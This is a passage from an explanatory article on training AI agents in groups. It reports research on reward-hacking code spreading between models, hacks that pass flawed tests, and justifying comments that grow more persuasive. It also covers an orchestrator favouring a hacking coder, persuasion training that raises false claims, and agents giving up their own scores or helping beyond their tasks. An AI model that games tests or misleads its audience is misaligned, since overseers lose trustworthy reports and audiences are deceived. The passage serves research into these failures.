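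The researchers then showed code from two of these agents to 14 other models, without training them further. Each model saw 3, 5 or 10 passing solutions to other problems before writing its own. A submission counted as a reward hack only if it contained a known bypass, passed the flawed test and failed a stricter one. The table shows how often selected models produced hacks after seeing code from the more influential of the two agents, a small open model.

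| Model shown the code | 3 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

A model that rarely hacked on the first attempt could still hack on a later one. When GPT-5.5 failed the test and could try again with the error messages, it produced a hack in 14.5% of these cases after seeing 3 examples and 24.9% after seeing 10. When a hacking agent acted as the planner and wrote only a plan in ordinary language, some of the coders that followed it also produced hacks.

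Hu and colleagues also studied chains in which each coder learns from the passing code of the one before. Let x be the small share of that code that is hacked. A coder that sees k examples has a chance of about kx of seeing one hack. If it copies that hack with probability θ₁, and otherwise solves the problem with probability u₀, the share of hacks in the next round is about Rx, where

R = kθ₁/u₀

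Hacking spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. With five examples and a 5% chance of copying, R is 0.5 when coders solve half the problems and 1.25 when they solve a fifth. Hacking spreads more easily on hard problems because there are fewer genuine solutions to dilute the hacks. In the experiments, genuine solutions generally diluted the hacks when the chain covered all the problems. When the chain covered hard problems, hacking persisted in several chains and grew in some. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains where hacking grew, comments justifying the hack became more common and more persuasive.

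Some orchestrators made the problem worse by giving more tasks to the hacking coder than to an honest version of the same model. Their goal was to get tasks solved correctly and cheaply, but they evaluated coders partly by their past results on the flawed test.

Correcting the first coder's reward would remove the source of the problem, but it would not help coders that already have hacked code in front of them. Asking these coders to review their own work reduced hacking in every model tested, though most still hacked sometimes. Separate reviewers blocked most hacks, but most reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that the code had passed the flawed test, and the strictest rejected some genuine solutions.

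### Models that compete for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a reward for beating a rival. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts based on real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. A model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 people simulated by another language model chose between them. Training then made the winning version more likely. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the reasons the audience gave.

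El and Zou matched the trained models against their untrained versions on new products, candidates and articles. Another model checked the messages for false or misleading claims. These are the results for the second method, with the win rate in percentage points above 50%.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
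| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Messages became less truthful in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more often while making fewer false claims. The largest relative increase in false posts was 189%, for Qwen on social media, but fewer than one in twenty of its posts were false even then.

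People also preferred the trained model's writing in the one case El and Zou checked, choosing the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

The model was rewarded for winning an audience, with no separate reward term for truthfulness. If G includes truthfulness, the added falsehoods are part of the objective gap. The experiment is weaker evidence about competition between learners, because the same model wrote both messages in each training pair and no rival was learning to respond.

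When El and Zou matched the two trained versions of a model against each other, the average margin was less than 2 points in every task. This suggests that if every competitor trained this way, most of the advantage over an untrained rival would disappear, while the extra false claims would remain. The competitors would end up roughly where they started, as in the robots' race for a clear view, but here much of the harm would fall on the audience.

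### The reward-sacrifice hypothesis

An online post in September 2026 hypothesized that training agents on the group's total score, when each also has its own, can teach an agent to give up its own score to help others. It also hypothesized that this habit can persist where scores are no longer pooled.

Suppose five agents each submit an answer, and each receives the total number of correct answers as its reward. One agent has a 90% chance of being right, and the other four have a 20% chance each, so the expected reward is 1.7. If the strong agent abandons its own answer to help the others, and their chances rise to 50% each, the expected reward is 2.0. The helper's own reward rises too under this training reward, so helping is a sacrifice only if the agent does the same when each agent's score counts separately.

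The author's starting point is a report by the research groups METR and Redwood Research on an incident involving OpenAI agents. Some agents gave up their own evaluation scores to gain information for others, and a few went on helping after finishing their own tasks. The author also cites three pieces of circumstantial evidence:

- OpenAI has said that it trains agents to communicate on shared tasks, and that it believes this training led other agents to cooperate without being given tools for it.
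- Anthropic did not report equally smooth cooperation among its own agents.
- OpenAI used team rewards in earlier game-playing systems, including the hide-and-seek agents.

None of this establishes that OpenAI trained the agents in the incident on pooled scores. A reply to the post proposed that the agents had instead learned to follow instructions they found in their surroundings, including requests from other agents, and reported examples that fit each explanation.

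An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would train copies of one model on the same tasks and with the same means of communication, rewarding some copies with the group's total and others with their own scores. They would then score every agent separately, varying how much its help was worth to others and whether anyone asked for it. If the hypothesis is right, the copies trained on totals would give up more of their own scores to help, especially when the benefit to others was large. If agents in both groups did so mainly when asked, that would favour the explanation based on instructions.

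Zarov and colleagues' tests are relevant but don't settle the question. Their agents increasingly offered to help teammates but did not become more cooperative in general. In a stag hunt for eight agents, where at least six had to hunt stag to succeed, the share choosing stag fell from 98% early in training to 56% at the end. In another scenario, two of eight crew members had to leave, and die, to save the rest. The share of agents who complied when a lottery picked them did not change significantly (61% early in training and 68% at the end). These agents had learned from one collective reward, so they had no separate scores to give up, and the tests had no comparison group trained on individual rewards.

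### Swarm results that carry over and tests still to run

The theorem about potential-based shaping applies to language models as well as simulated robots because it depends on the form of the reward, not the kind of agent. Bonuses for hiring or delegating and penalties for time generally don't have the required form. Gradually reducing these terms to zero, as Moonshot does, restores the original objective, but the policy learned under the bonuses can still affect the final result of training.

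Assigning credit is also difficult in teams of language models, although *Avalon-M1* shows that a team of nine can improve without solving this problem. Zarov and colleagues did not test whether difference rewards would have worked better. They mention other work that applies a similar idea to language models, and they offer their own method as a baseline.

There is much less evidence on whether these teams settle into stable but inferior arrangements like the full school of fish. A shared reward does not rule this out, as the stag hunt with pooled payoffs showed. Neither DeepSeek nor Zarov and colleagues report a deviation test, which could show whether any single agent was still able to raise the team's reward.
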